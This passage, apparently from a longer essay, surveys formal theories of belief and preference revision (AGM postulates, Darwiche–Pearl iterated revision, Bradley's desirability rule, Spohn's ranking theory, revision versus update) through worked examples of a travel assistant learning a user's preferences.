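$P_1$ corresponds to Closure, Success, Inclusion and Consistency in AGM theory, and $P_2$ to Vacuity. $P_3$ and $P_4$ correspond to Superexpansion and Subexpansion, but they hold only under an extra condition. Suppose the assistant trusts the comparison 1 over 2 most, then 2 over 3, then 3 over 4. If Alice says only that she prefers cars to trains (4 over 1), the assistant keeps the first two comparisons and drops the last, which gives 4, 1, 2, 3. If she says at the same time that she also prefers planes to trains (3 over 1), the assistant still keeps 1 over 2, so it must drop 2 over 3. It can then keep 3 over 4, the comparison it trusts least, and the result is 3, 4, 1, 2.

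Haret and Wallner therefore apply $P_3$ and $P_4$ only to "coordinated" inputs, where the second input does not block a combination of old comparisons that the first allowed. With that restriction, they prove that a revision method satisfies all four postulates exactly when some ranking of the direct comparisons could have produced it. Like the AGM theorems, this result does not determine which ranking to use. Haret and Wallner give two simple examples, one that treats all direct comparisons as equal and one that favours those nearer the top of the ordering.

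The procedure also assumes that someone supplied the direct comparisons and that the rest follow from them. This does not hold for Alice's assistant, because her three bookings compared trains with planes, which are not neighbours in its ordering, and its ranking of coaches may be little more than a guess. A ranking of all the comparisons, including those between options further apart, would suit the assistant better. Haret and Wallner leave that extension for future work.

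### Choosing the nearest ordering

Another approach measures how far each possible ordering is from the old one and picks the nearest. Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, imagine a streaming service that ranks an arthouse film above a biopic and the biopic above a comedy for one user. The user then says they prefer the comedy to the arthouse film. The usual measure, the Kendall tau distance, counts the pairs that two orderings put in opposite order. Two of the orderings that place the comedy above the arthouse film are at distance 2 from the old one, (comedy, arthouse, biopic) and (biopic, comedy, arthouse). The full reversal (comedy, biopic, arthouse) is at distance 3, so the method excludes it.

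That leaves two orderings tied as the nearest. They agree only that the comedy beats the arthouse film, but a service that recorded just this would allow the rejected ordering again. It would also have to record that the biopic comes first or last, which no list of comparisons can express. Haret and Wallner prove that every distance meeting four mild conditions has this problem. One exception is a crude measure that treats all different orderings as equally far apart. A service using it would discard everything it had recorded about the user's tastes in film whenever a new preference conflicted with them.

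Hansson's model can represent the tie because it describes a state of mind as a set of orderings and accepts only the preferences that all of them share. Alice's assistant could also use the tie to decide what to ask. Her answer to "Would you rather take a coach or a train?" would distinguish between the two nearest orderings.

### Bradley's rule for desirabilities

An ordering does not record how much better one option is than another. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, describes a person by two functions: probabilities $p$, and desirabilities $v$, which measure how welcome it would be to learn that something is true. Let $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ be mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case. If experience changes their probabilities or desirabilities, the new desirability $w$ of any prospect $X$ is

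$$w(X) = \sum_i \left[v(X \wedge A_i) + w(A_i) - v(A_i)\right] q(A_i \mid X)$$

where $q$ is the new probability function, which comes from Jeffrey's rule. For each $A_i$, the person takes the old desirability of $X$ together with $A_i$, shifts it by however much $A_i$ itself has gained or lost, and then averages the results.

If only tastes change, then $q = p$. The terms $v(X \wedge A_i)\,p(A_i \mid X)$ add up to $v(X)$, which leaves a simpler rule:

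$$w(X) = v(X) + \sum_i \left[w(A_i) - v(A_i)\right] p(A_i \mid X)$$

Suppose half the trips open to Alice are low-emission, and she comes to care less about emissions. Low-emission trips lose 3 points and the others gain 3. A train trip with a 0.9 chance of being low-emission loses $3 \times 0.9 - 3 \times 0.1 = 2.4$ points, and a flight with a 0.1 chance gains 2.4. If trains were 4 points ahead of flights, they are now 0.8 behind. A window seat is equally likely on low-emission trips and other trips, so its desirability stays the same. The rule therefore changes the preferences that depend on the changed taste and keeps the others the same, as the stability test requires.

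The rule is correct only if the person's conditional preferences (her preferences supposing that a given $A_i$ is true) stay fixed. In one of Bradley's examples, a guest with hay fever hopes that a friend will not serve lunch outside. The pollen count turns out to be low, and now the guest would rather eat outside. The guest always preferred eating outside on low-pollen days, and only the probability that today is one has changed. But an experience can also change conditional preferences directly, as when someone learns about the effects of alcohol by drinking it. Bradley therefore presents the result mainly as a description of when the rule applies.

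The rule is also reversible as long as none of the $A_i$ drops to probability zero. If the assistant misheard Alice, it can restore the old probabilities of the $A_i$ and recover all the others, which ordinary conditionalisation does not allow.

### Three cases

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compared Bradley's rule with Hansson's model. A diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan without changing any beliefs about the restaurants. Bradley's rule needs the new desirabilities of the $A_i$ before it can calculate anything else. Here the $A_i$ are the three restaurants themselves, so the formula reduces to $w(X) = w(X)$. Any three numbers that put Chinese above Afghan satisfy it, wherever Bangladeshi ends up, which is why Grüne-Yanoff calls the rule's advice ambiguous.

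Hansson's model picks the orderings that differ least from the old one. To make the comparison with the Bayesian model fair, Grüne-Yanoff added two similarity measures to the Bayesian model. One counts how many options need a new value, and the other measures how far the values move.

| New ordering | Changed comparisons | Reassigned values | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
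| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 6 | 2 | 2/3 |

The numbers for changed comparisons are twice the Kendall tau distance because each reversal removes one comparison and adds its opposite. For reassigned values, the first two orderings each need only one move, either Afghan to the bottom or Chinese to the top, but the third needs two. For the size of change, the old values are 3, 2 and 1, and each new ordering uses the same three numbers. The values change by a total of 4 points in each ordering. Dividing that by their average, 2, and by the number of options, 3, gives 2/3. Grüne-Yanoff thinks the third ordering is plainly the most drastic because it keeps none of the diner's preferences, and so counts this last measure as a failure.

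The second case adds a fourth option. The old ordering is A, B, C, D, and the person comes to prefer C to A, which leaves twelve possible orderings. The two Bayesian measures make different mistakes. Moving A from the top to the bottom ties for the fewest values reassigned, since only A's value changes, but it reverses three comparisons. Swapping A and C also reverses three comparisons, yet it ties for the smallest change by size. Only C, A, B, D and B, C, A, D are among the best orderings on both measures. Counting reversed comparisons picks the same two, which are also the only complete orderings that Haret and Wallner's procedure can return.

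The third case involves comparisons a person has never made. Two people prefer A to B and B to C, but only one also prefers A to C. Both then come to prefer C to B, and later B to A. The person who never compared A with C ends up with C over B and B over A, and has nothing else to give up. The other must choose between two equally close orderings. Hansson's model can represent this difference if it forbids cycles but does not require transitivity. Numerical desirabilities erase it, because any numbers that rank A above B and B above C also rank A above C. The same difference would arise between two versions of an assistant if one stored "trains over planes" as a finding and the other held it only as a consequence of other findings.

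Grüne-Yanoff concedes that Hansson's model has trouble with defeaters. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, a new preference for Chinese over Afghan may be a reason to prefer Chinese over Bangladeshi too. The model's user can mark some comparisons as the first to give way, but cannot specify a rule such as "if this comparison changes, that one must change as well". Grüne-Yanoff adds that the full reversal would then be the most coherent result. This claim is too strong, because the ordering Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi also puts Chinese above both. The shared chef counts against the ordering Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan, which puts Chinese between the two similar restaurants and which Hansson's measure ranks joint best. The concession is still correct, and it matters for Alice. If she now prefers planes to trains because she is short of time, she probably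 prefers them to coaches too.

The ambiguity objection applies to someone changing their own tastes. An assistant that is uncertain about Alice's tastes can use that uncertainty to decide how far to move each estimate. Suppose it estimates that trains are worth 3 points to her, coaches 2 and planes 1, with independent and normally distributed errors. It then concludes from her remark that a plane is worth 1 point more to her than a train. The difference between the two has to change by 3 points, and conditionalisation splits this change between the two estimates in proportion to their variances.

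| Which estimate was less certain | Plane | Train | Coach | New ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes, with 8 times the variance | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2 | Plane, train, coach |
| Trains, with 8 times the variance | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2 | Coach, plane, train |
| Neither | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Plane, coach, train |

The variances act as an entrenchment ranking and determine where coaches are placed in the ordering. In the last row, they produce the full reversal, the only ordering that counting comparisons rules out.

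### When minimal change agrees with Bayesian updating

The two approaches need not conflict. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026) studies how a person's preferences among acts change when they learn that an event has occurred. In its theory of minimal change, the person trusts some preferences more than others and uses them as anchors. If the anchors are the person's conditional preferences, together with their preferences among acts whose outcome is the same whatever happens, only one revision is admissible, and it matches Bayesian conditioning. If the anchors include certain unconditional preferences instead, the person may have to revise the conditional ones, and the result can differ from the Bayesian one.

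Suppose Alice generally prefers trains to planes, but prefers planes during a rail strike. Then she learns there is a strike. If we hold her conditional preference fixed, she now prefers to fly, as a Bayesian would expect. If we instead hold "trains over planes" fixed, she still prefers trains and has to give up her conditional preference. For an assistant, holding the conditional preference fixed is clearly better here. Builders who tell it never to question "Alice prefers trains" would be making the other choice, perhaps without noticing.

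A companion paper, *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* (2026), finds a further difference when a person's beliefs are too vague for a single probability function. The standard approach then uses a set of functions and conditionalises each one. This can force the person to drop preferences that a minimal change could have kept, and it can make beliefs vaguer, which is called dilation. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Alice's meeting is in Paris, and the assistant has no idea how likely her colleague is to be free that day. If the assistant learns that either the meeting is in Paris and her colleague is free, or neither is true, its probability for Paris goes from one half to anything between zero and one. Minimal change can prevent this if "Paris is as likely as not" is among the anchors.

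### Minimal change in guesses about someone else

Grüne-Yanoff's case against the Bayesian model rests on a principle of conservatism, under which a person may keep a preference that is consistent with their others until they have a good enough reason to drop it, and should make no unnecessary changes. The three arguments for this principle are all about a person's own preferences. Haret and Wallner ask for the same restraint from a streaming service, but its preferences are guesses about what somebody else prefers, so the arguments look different in that case.

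The first argument is that changing one's preferences takes effort. A person has to work out which ones to change and then live up to the decision, which is hard if the old preference is an appetite or an addiction. An assistant has no cravings to overcome and can rewrite its record of Alice with almost no effort. Grüne-Yanoff also relies on this effort to argue for counting changed comparisons rather than reassigned values or the size of the change, so that choice loses much of its support too. Some of the effort does shift to Alice, because if one remark about planes rearranges her whole profile, she has more to check and perhaps more to correct.

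The second argument is that preferences are also a kind of capital because they preserve the results of reasoning that the person may have forgotten. This applies to an assistant that has kept its conclusions but discarded the evidence. An assistant that still has the booking records can infer the ordering from them again. It also has less reason to trust its past reasoning than is assumed in the argument, since Alice has just shown that one of the results was wrong.

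The third argument is that stable preferences help make people who they are and allow them to plan ahead. Alice's identity does not depend on her assistant's notes, though her plans might if she counts on the assistant to keep booking as it did last month. Even then, a stable record of the wrong preferences would serve her badly.

A better argument for minimal change in an assistant is that it often finds the most probable ordering. Suppose the assistant ranks Alice's options as train, coach, plane, and each comparison has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Each reversal then makes an ordering nine times less likely. Once Alice says that she prefers planes to trains, the two nearest orderings, which each reverse two comparisons, are the most probable at about 0.47 each, and the full reversal has a probability of about 0.05.

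But errors often have a common cause. Suppose the assistant took its ordering from a form on which Alice gave trains a 1, coaches a 2 and planes a 3, and there is a 5% chance that she meant 3 as the top mark. Her remark is expected if the assistant misread the scale and very surprising otherwise, so it raises the probability of a misreading from 5% to about 71%. The full reversal now has a probability of about 60%, and the other two orderings have about 20% each. An assistant committed to minimal change would discard the most probable ordering because it differs too much from a recorded ordering that is probably reversed.

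Minimal change is therefore reasonable for an assistant that knows nothing about how its errors arose. If it does know, perhaps because it kept its evidence, it should use that knowledge to decide how much of the ordering to change. In the case of the form, it could also ask Alice which end of the scale was the top.

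## Repeated and doubtful corrections

Alice will correct her assistant many times over the years, and some of what it hears about her will be wrong or come from somebody else. Stability across a series of corrections requires three things: beliefs unrelated to a correction should stay the same, an earlier correction should keep its effect after later ones, and the order of the remarks should matter only when it carries information. If Alice says in March that she cares about emissions and in June that she doesn't, the assistant needs the order to know which remark is current. If she rules out two explanations of her travel in one conversation, the order doesn't matter.

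### What AGM theory leaves open

Suppose the assistant considers three explanations for why Alice takes the train: she wants to cut her emissions, she finds trains comfortable, or she saves money because flying would add two taxi fares to the ticket price. It assumes exactly one is true and ranks emissions as the most plausible, then comfort, then price. Alice says it isn't emissions, so the assistant now believes it's comfort. Then she says it isn't comfort either.

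The assistant should conclude that the reason is price, but the AGM postulates don't require this. They also let it conclude that the reason is emissions, or leave open which of the two it is, because they supply no new ranking after the first revision. Spohn, in *Ranks AGM Style*, calls this problem vital and writes that until someone solves it, belief revision theory "does not deserve its name".

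In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates for belief states, which include a ranking of possible worlds as well as the belief set.

| Postulate | When it applies | What it requires after revising by $p$ and then by $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | $q$ implies $p$ | The same beliefs as after revising by $q$ alone |
| DP2 | $q$ implies $\neg p$ | The same beliefs as after revising by $q$ alone |
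| DP3 | Revising by $q$ alone would lead the agent to accept $p$ | The agent accepts $p$ |
| DP4 | Revising by $q$ alone would not lead the agent to reject $p$ | The agent does not reject $p$ |

Together they mean that revising by $p$ keeps the order among the worlds where $p$ is true and among those where it is false, and never moves a world from the first group down relative to one from the second.

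None of the four postulates settles Alice's case. "It isn't comfort" neither implies nor contradicts "it isn't emissions", so DP1 and DP2 don't apply. If the assistant had heard only "it isn't comfort", it would have kept believing "it's emissions", so DP3 and DP4 don't apply either.

### Emissions, comfort or price

Two well-known operations satisfy all four postulates but give different results in Alice's case. In Craig Boutilier's natural revision, the assistant moves only the most plausible worlds that fit the input to the top of the ranking and leaves the order of the other worlds unchanged. In Abhaya Nayak's lexicographic revision, it moves every world that fits the input above every world that doesn't.

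| | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Emissions, comfort, price | Emissions, comfort, price |
| After "not emissions" | Comfort, emissions, price | Comfort, price, emissions |
| After "not comfort" | Emissions, comfort, price | Price, emissions, comfort |

Natural revision brings the assistant back to its original ranking, as if Alice had said nothing. If she repeats both remarks, the assistant will switch to comfort and back to emissions, and it will never consider price. Natural revision also fails the demand about order, because the assistant ends up believing whichever explanation she ruled out first. If she had ruled out comfort first, it would have ended up believing comfort.

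Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, retell Darwiche and Pearl's example against natural revision. Someone thinks an animal is a bird, then sees that it is red, then learns from an expert that it isn't a bird. Under natural revision, she stops believing that it is red. Booth and Meyer prevent this with a stronger postulate, under which an agent who has learned $p$ still believes it after a later input $q$ if $p$ is compatible with what she would have believed after $q$ alone. This preserves the belief that the animal is red but doesn't help Alice, since the assistant would have believed emissions after "not comfort" alone. Their proposal, restrained revision, changes the ranking as little as their conditions allow, and the assistant still goes back to believing emissions.

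A postulate called Recalcitrance does guarantee the right answer. It requires the agent to keep believing $p$ after learning $q$ whenever the two are logically compatible, as "not emissions" and "not comfort" are. Lexicographic revision satisfies Recalcitrance. The drawback, as Booth and Meyer point out, is that the agent's earlier beliefs then have no influence on whether it keeps $p$.

Suppose the assistant has receipts showing that Alice buys first-class tickets. A colleague remarks that anyone who buys first class cares about comfort, and the assistant accepts this. Then Alice says she doesn't care about comfort. The colleague's generalisation is compatible with her remark, so under lexicographic revision the assistant keeps the generalisation and concludes that Alice doesn't buy first-class tickets, despite the receipts. Under natural or restrained revision, the assistant still believes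 that she buys them and drops the generalisation.

So each of the three operations gets one of these cases wrong. The cases differ in whether the earlier input came from Alice, who knows why she travels, or from her colleague, who was guessing. Booth and Meyer suggest looking for a principled way to choose an operation to suit the context. For an assistant, that context would obviously include the source of each remark.

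### When unrelated beliefs should move

Requiring unrelated beliefs to stay unchanged can conflict with the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Suppose the assistant believes that Alice prefers trains and wants window seats. She says, "I'd rather fly now, and I still want a window seat." A minute later she adds, "Actually, not a window seat." This contradicts part of her first remark, so DP2 requires the assistant to believe what it would have believed if it had heard only the second. It would then have kept its belief about trains, so it goes back to booking them, although Alice has only changed her mind about the seat.

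Parikh's requirement, that revision leave unchanged any part of the belief set unrelated to the input, gives the right result here. But Aravanis, Peppas and Williams prove in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* that whenever a belief set divides into two unrelated parts, this requirement conflicts with DP2 in every belief state that has those beliefs, and with each of the other three postulates in at least one of those states.

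Robert Stalnaker's best-known counterexample to DP2 has the same form. Two witnesses report at the same moment on two different coins, and a more reliable witness then contradicts one of them. Under DP2, the agent discards both reports. In a possible defence that Lin describes, the agent's real input was "Carla says the coin landed tails", which nobody has contradicted. The assistant could similarly record that Alice said something, instead of treating what she said as the input. It could also split her remark about flying and window seats into two corrections, so that withdrawing one leaves the other in place.

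But sometimes a belief about trains *should* change when Alice talks about seats. Suppose she says, "You've got one of those two things wrong", and the assistant guesses that it was wrong about trains. Then she says, "It's the window seat." Under DP1, the assistant correctly concludes that she prefers trains after all. Parikh's requirement makes it go on believing that she doesn't, because its current beliefs about trains and seats look unrelated, even though her first remark connected them.

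An assistant can get both cases right if it stores the remarks and works out its conclusions again each time, since a ranking of worlds preserves less information. Aravanis and colleagues also prove that a ranking alone cannot reproduce some policies that the four postulates permit, because an agent may return to the same ranking and then respond differently to the same input.

### Evidence with a weight

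Conditionalisation on the same evidence gives the same result in any order. Suppose the assistant's odds on emissions, comfort and price are 60 to 30 to 10, and Alice is ten times as likely to deny a false explanation as a true one. If she denies emissions, the odds become 6 to 30 to 10. If she then denies comfort, they become 6 to 3 to 10. Price is now the most probable explanation, at about 0.53, and the odds would be the same if she had denied comfort first.

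The answer depends on how much weight a denial has. If Alice were a fifth as likely to deny a true explanation as a false one, the final odds would be 12 to 6 to 10, and emissions would again be the most likely explanation. Natural revision led to the same belief, but the Bayesian assistant retains all the earlier evidence. If she ruled out emissions once more, and the assistant could treat this as fresh evidence, it would then favor price.

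When the order does carry information, as in Alice's remarks in March and June, the builders have to include the dates in the evidence and design the model to allow for changes in her values. Otherwise the assistant averages a current remark with an outdated one.

Ranking theory, which Wolfgang Spohn published in 1988, combines accepted statements with degrees of firmness. It gives each possible world $w$ a whole number $\kappa(w)$, its rank, which measures how firmly the agent disbelieves it. At least one world has rank 0. The rank of a statement is the lowest rank of any world where it is true, and the agent believes $p$ if $\kappa(\neg p)$ is above 0. That number is also the firmness of the belief. To accept $p$ with firmness $d$, the agent changes the ranks as follows:

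$$\kappa'(w) = \begin{cases} \kappa(w) - \kappa(p) & \text{if } p \text{ is true in } w \\ \kappa(w) - \kappa(\neg p) + d & \text{if } p \text{ is false in } w \end{cases}$$

*Belief Revision II* (2013) presents this rule as the counterpart of Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Suppose emissions has rank 0, comfort 1 and price 3. The assistant's resulting beliefs depend on how firmly it accepts each denial.

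| Firmness of each denial | Ranks of emissions, comfort, price after "not emissions" | After "not comfort" | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Emissions |
| 2 | 2, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0 | Emissions or price |
| 3 | 3, 0, 2 | 1, 3, 0 | Price |

The assistant can also undo a change, which ordinary conditionalisation doesn't allow. Suppose it accepts "not emissions" with firmness 3, which gives the ranks 3, 0, 2, and then finds that it misheard. It believed emissions with firmness 1 before the change, so accepting emissions with that firmness again returns the ranks to exactly 0, 1, 3. It only has to remember one number for each change and undo the changes in reverse order.

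Spohn's rule does less well on the demand about order. If Alice rules out comfort first, and accepting each denial has firmness 3, the assistant ends up undecided between comfort and price. This happens because $d$ fixes how firmly the assistant disbelieves a denied explanation afterwards, whatever it thought before. If each denial instead added a fixed number of points to the explanation's rank, the order would make no difference. Aravanis and colleagues show that Spohn's rule is also incompatible with Parikh's requirement when agents use the rule for revision.

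### Accepting what is probable enough

An assistant that stores probabilities still has to decide what to tell Alice about herself and what to assume when it makes bookings. A simple rule is to accept every statement whose probability is above some threshold, such as 0.95. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis, although Locke proposed no such threshold.

The rule faces the lottery problem. Suppose Alice is planning a trip to one of 25 cities, and the assistant has no idea which. For each city, the probability that she is not going there is 0.96, so the assistant accepts 25 statements that together rule out every city. It also accepts that she is going to one of them. Each statement is reasonable on its own, but together they are contradictory. The same problem arises in larger profiles even without a lottery. If the assistant has 20 independent beliefs about Alice, each with probability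 0.96, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.44.

The threshold rule also departs from AGM theory when new evidence arrives. Under AGM revision, learning something one already believes changes nothing. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the assistant gives probability 0.81 to "Alice prefers trains" and 0.81 to "Alice wants a window seat", with no chance that both are false. It accepts both. If Alice then confirms that she prefers trains, the probability that she wants a window seat falls to about 0.77, and the assistant stops believing that she wants one, even though she only confirmed something it already believed.

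With a low enough threshold, it would even switch to the opposite belief. If the assistant accepts $p$ and $q$ at a threshold $t$, then $p$ has a probability above $t$, and "$p$ but not $q$" has a probability below $1-t$. After it learns $p$, the probability of $\neg q$ is therefore below $(1-t)/t$. This is no higher than $t$ as long as

$$t \geq \frac{\sqrt{5}-1}{2} \approx 0.62$$

According to *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023), the ban on such reversals is the only AGM principle, of those it examines, that holds under the threshold rule, and it holds only above this value. The paper's own account is closer to AGM theory. In that account, learning something already accepted never makes the agent give up a belief, but learning something merely compatible with its beliefs can.

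Losing beliefs in that second way is sometimes an improvement. Suppose the assistant accepts any claim with a probability above 0.9. After Alice takes three train trips, it believes that she wants to cut her emissions, with a probability of about 0.92. It gives a probability of 0.1 to an ear infection that would explain the trips, so it has no settled view on the infection. When Alice mentions the infection, the assistant drops its belief about her emissions, which Vacuity would not have allowed.

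To avoid the lottery problem, Lin and Kevin Kelly, and separately Hannes Leitgeb, replaced the fixed threshold with comparisons between complete possibilities. Under Leitgeb's criterion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, the agent may rule out a group of possibilities if each one it keeps is more probable than the whole group combined. It can't rule out any of the 25 cities. For Alice's travel, where the odds were 6 to 3 to 10, it may accept price, since 10 is more than 6 and 3 combined. It may also be more cautious and rule out only comfort.

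The result depends on how the builders divide the possibilities. If they split price into "cheaper tickets" and "no taxi fares", with odds of 5 each, neither is more probable than all the other explanations combined. The assistant can then no longer accept price, although Alice has said nothing new. An assistant that used this criterion to decide when to stop asking questions would ask more of them because its list was longer.

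Sven Ove Hansson found a closer match between the two traditions by using hyperreal numbers, which include numbers infinitely close to 1 but not equal to it. If an agent fully believes the statements whose probability is 1 or infinitely close to 1, and updates its probabilities by Jeffrey's rule, then its full beliefs change exactly as in AGM revision for any consistent input. So a probabilistic agent can satisfy the AGM postulates, but only if it treats its full beliefs as infinitely more secure than anything it merely thinks likely, and three train bookings would not justify treating a belief that way.

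### Inputs the assistant may reject

An assistant that reads email and web pages can't accept everything it reads about Alice. A hotel newsletter may contain the sentence "Alice wants the premium suite". Logicians have designed several kinds of non-prioritised revision, in which new input doesn't automatically take precedence over old beliefs.

In David Makinson's screened revision, someone specifies a set of potential core beliefs. The agent accepts an input only if it is consistent with the core beliefs it currently holds, and it never gives up those beliefs to accept an input. The builders of Alice's assistant might include "she doesn't want to spend more than her budget" and "she doesn't want her medical details shared" in the core, so that nothing in a newsletter could make the assistant drop either belief.

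Nothing Alice says can correct an error in the core, because a core belief, like a belief with a probability of one, can't be revised by new evidence. The error remains until someone edits the core itself. The order of inputs can also matter a great deal. If the potential core includes both "she wants her employer to see her itinerary" and its negation, whichever the assistant accepts first is protected from then on. Anything the assistant has only inferred about Alice should therefore stay out of the core, and she should be able to change what is in it.

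Credibility-limited revision uses a set of credible sentences. If the input is in the set, the agent revises its beliefs in the usual way, and if not, it leaves them unchanged. The set takes no account of who is speaking, so "Alice doesn't care about emissions" is treated the same whether it comes from Alice or from an airline's advertisement. The builders can avoid this by making "Alice said that she doesn't care about emissions" the input, and then deciding separately when the assistant should believe what she said. Lin warns that this approach has no obvious stopping point, since one could go further and accept only that she uttered certain words.

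Rejecting an input outright also leaves no trace of it. If Alice says ten times that she dislikes aisle seats and the assistant finds this not credible each time, the tenth remark has no more effect than the first. A Bayesian assistant would normally come to believe her. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez designed a logical operation called improvement that allows something similar. An input makes a statement more plausible without necessarily making the agent believe it, so a later input can be enough to convince the agent.

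In selective revision, the agent accepts only part of what it hears. A function $f$ turns the input into a weaker statement that follows from it, and the agent revises by that:

$$K \circ p = K * f(p)$$

Suppose Alice says, "I've never cared about emissions", but two years ago she wrote to the assistant that she was taking trains for the climate. The assistant could accept that she doesn't care now, which follows from her remark, and leave open whether she ever did. It would then stop the offsets without having to disbelieve her old message.

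The same function could also discard too much of a correction. "She doesn't care about emissions on short trips" follows from what Alice said too, and an assistant that accepted only this would keep buying offsets for long trips. Alice would probably assume it had accepted the whole correction and see no reason to repeat it, so an assistant that accepts part of a correction should tell her which part.

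The logic doesn't determine who chooses the core, the credible sentences or the function $f$. If the assistant chooses them using its current beliefs, it will tend to reject the corrections that surprise it most, which are the ones a badly mistaken assistant needs. If the builders write a fixed list, they have to foresee what people will say. It would be better for the builders to decide who may correct what, with Alice having the final word on her own tastes and her employer on the fares it will pay. The assistant would then judge only whether a message really came from that person and what it meant. Following every authorised correction might not be enough to make the assistant corrigible, but it could at least stop buying offsets as soon as Alice objects, even while it still doubts what she says about her reasons.

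## Changed values and mistaken inferences

When Alice says "I don't care about emissions", either the assistant misread her earlier or her values have changed. Logicians use revision when an agent learns more about an unchanged world, and update when the world has changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) drew this distinction with databases and robots in mind, in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*. It also applies to values, because what Alice wants is part of the world that the assistant is trying to describe.

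### A quiet room or a sea view

A hotel's records show that Alice asked for either a quiet room or a sea view, but not which. The assistant takes this to mean that she wants exactly one of the two. Then it learns that she wants quiet. If she already wanted quiet when she made the request, that is what she asked for, and she does not want the view. If she started wanting quiet only recently, perhaps because she now sleeps badly, she could have asked for either, and she may still want the view.

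Revision gives the first answer. "She wants quiet" is compatible with the assistant's beliefs, so Vacuity requires the assistant to add the statement and keep everything else, including "exactly one". Update gives the second answer, because the assistant takes each possibility separately and makes the smallest change needed for her to want quiet in it.

| What Alice may have wanted before | After the smallest change |
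|---|---|
| Quiet, no view | Quiet, no view |
| View, no quiet | Quiet and view |

In symbols, let $[K]$ be the worlds that fit the assistant's beliefs and $[p]$ those where the input is true. Then

$$[K * p] = \min([p], \leq_K) \qquad\text{and}\qquad [K \diamond p] = \bigcup_{w \in [K]} \min([p], \leq_w)$$

Revision uses one plausibility ordering for the whole belief set, whereas update ($\diamond$) uses a separate ordering for each world and collects the results.

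The postulates for update do not determine which worlds are nearest. Aravanis (2021) shows in *Relevance in Belief Update* that some operations satisfy all of them and still give the same answer as revision in cases like this one. A version of Parikh's requirement excludes these operations by requiring updates to preserve whatever part of each world is unrelated to the input. But shared vocabulary is a poor guide to which values are related. If Alice wants quiet because she now travels with a baby who naps behind closed curtains, she may no longer want a view either.

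The postulates also don't help the assistant choose between revision and update. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, shows that AGM revision is formally a stricter form of a common version of update, and points out that neither theory represents whether the world is static. The builders or the assistant must decide that before applying either one.

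### When did she change?

Treating every correction as an update can lead to implausible conclusions. Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, describe someone who parks her car with a full tank, goes indoors, and later finds the car where she left it. Then she notices that the tank is no longer full. Her husband has a key and may have taken the car out, but under update she concludes that the fuel disappeared in the last few moments. On their analysis, update always selects the explanation in which things stay normal for as long as possible, and it never changes beliefs about the past.

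An assistant that relied on update would therefore conclude, each time Alice corrected it, that she had just changed her mind. It would never discover that its way of inferring values from bookings was unsound. Friedman and Halpern prove that update preserves correct beliefs if the agent starts with correct ones and learns enough about each change. An assistant that starts with a guess based on three train trips can't rely on this result, because the guess may be wrong.

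Their remedy is to put dates in the statements. Unlike "Alice cares about emissions", the statement "Alice cared about emissions in January" can't become false later, so the assistant can use revision for dated statements even when her values change. When she makes her remark in June, the assistant has to give up one of two beliefs: that she cared in January, or that people who care in January usually still care in June. If the first belief came only from her bookings, it should probably be the less entrenched, and the assistant concludes that it misread her. If she told the assistant in January that she was worried about the climate, the first belief should be the more entrenched, and the assistant concludes that she changed.

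### Values that drift

Bayesian updating over a fixed reward function also treats her values as static. The probabilistic counterpart of update is a hidden preference state that can shift between observations. Let $p$ be the probability that Alice cares about emissions, and give her a 10% chance each month of switching either way. Before any new evidence arrives, the probability a month later is

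$$p' = 0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$$

The three train trips had raised $p$ to 0.964. Without further evidence, it decays to about 0.87 after one month, 0.65 after five and 0.55 after ten. Even an assistant that was sure in January that she cared gives a probability of only 0.9 that she still cares in February, because her values may have drifted. It remains sure that she cared in January.

The decay changes what the assistant does. In the static model, her remark lowered the probability from 0.96 to 0.69, and the assistant kept buying offsets. If she makes the remark after one month of drift, the same likelihoods lower the probability to 0.36. The offsets are then worth about 1.4 points to her on average, less than their price of 2, so the assistant stops buying them.

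By tracking her earlier and present values together, the assistant can also compare the two explanations.

| When she took the trips | Now | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cared | Cares | 0.868 | 0.36 |
| Cared | Does not care | 0.096 | 0.48 |
| Did not care | Cares | 0.004 | Under 0.01 |
| Did not care | Does not care | 0.032 | 0.16 |

If she doesn't care now, a change of mind is three times as likely as a misreading, assuming a 10% monthly rate of change. If the assumed rate is 1%, a misreading is nearly four times as likely as a change of mind.

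To decide between the two, the assistant needs evidence that bears on the earlier period:

- *Her wording.* If the assistant expects the word "never" from half of those who never cared and from 5% of those who changed, hearing it turns odds of 3 to 1 for a change into 10 to 3 against.
- *Traces from the time.* If she also chose a green electricity tariff that winter, she probably did care then.
- *Undercutters.* Once the assistant learns of the ear infection, the trips no longer suggest that she ever cared, and a change becomes nine times *less* likely than the alternative.
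- *The pattern of errors.* A changed value produces predictions that succeed up to some date and then fail. A misreading should produce failures from the start.

The last of these requires the assistant to have kept its old predictions. The answer also matters for past bookings, since last year's offsets were worth buying if her values have changed since then, but a mistake if she never cared.

Assuming a single rate of change for everything people want or value would be crude. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that hunger and scarcity alter what people want from one moment to the next, whereas broad values shift with life stage and between generations. People also reverse their plans as the time to choose approaches. Alice may intend in January to take the slow train in June, ask for a flight the day before, and still intend to take the train in December. A simple drift model would count two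 changes of value, although she has one stable habit of preferring convenience at the last minute.

### Changes the assistant causes

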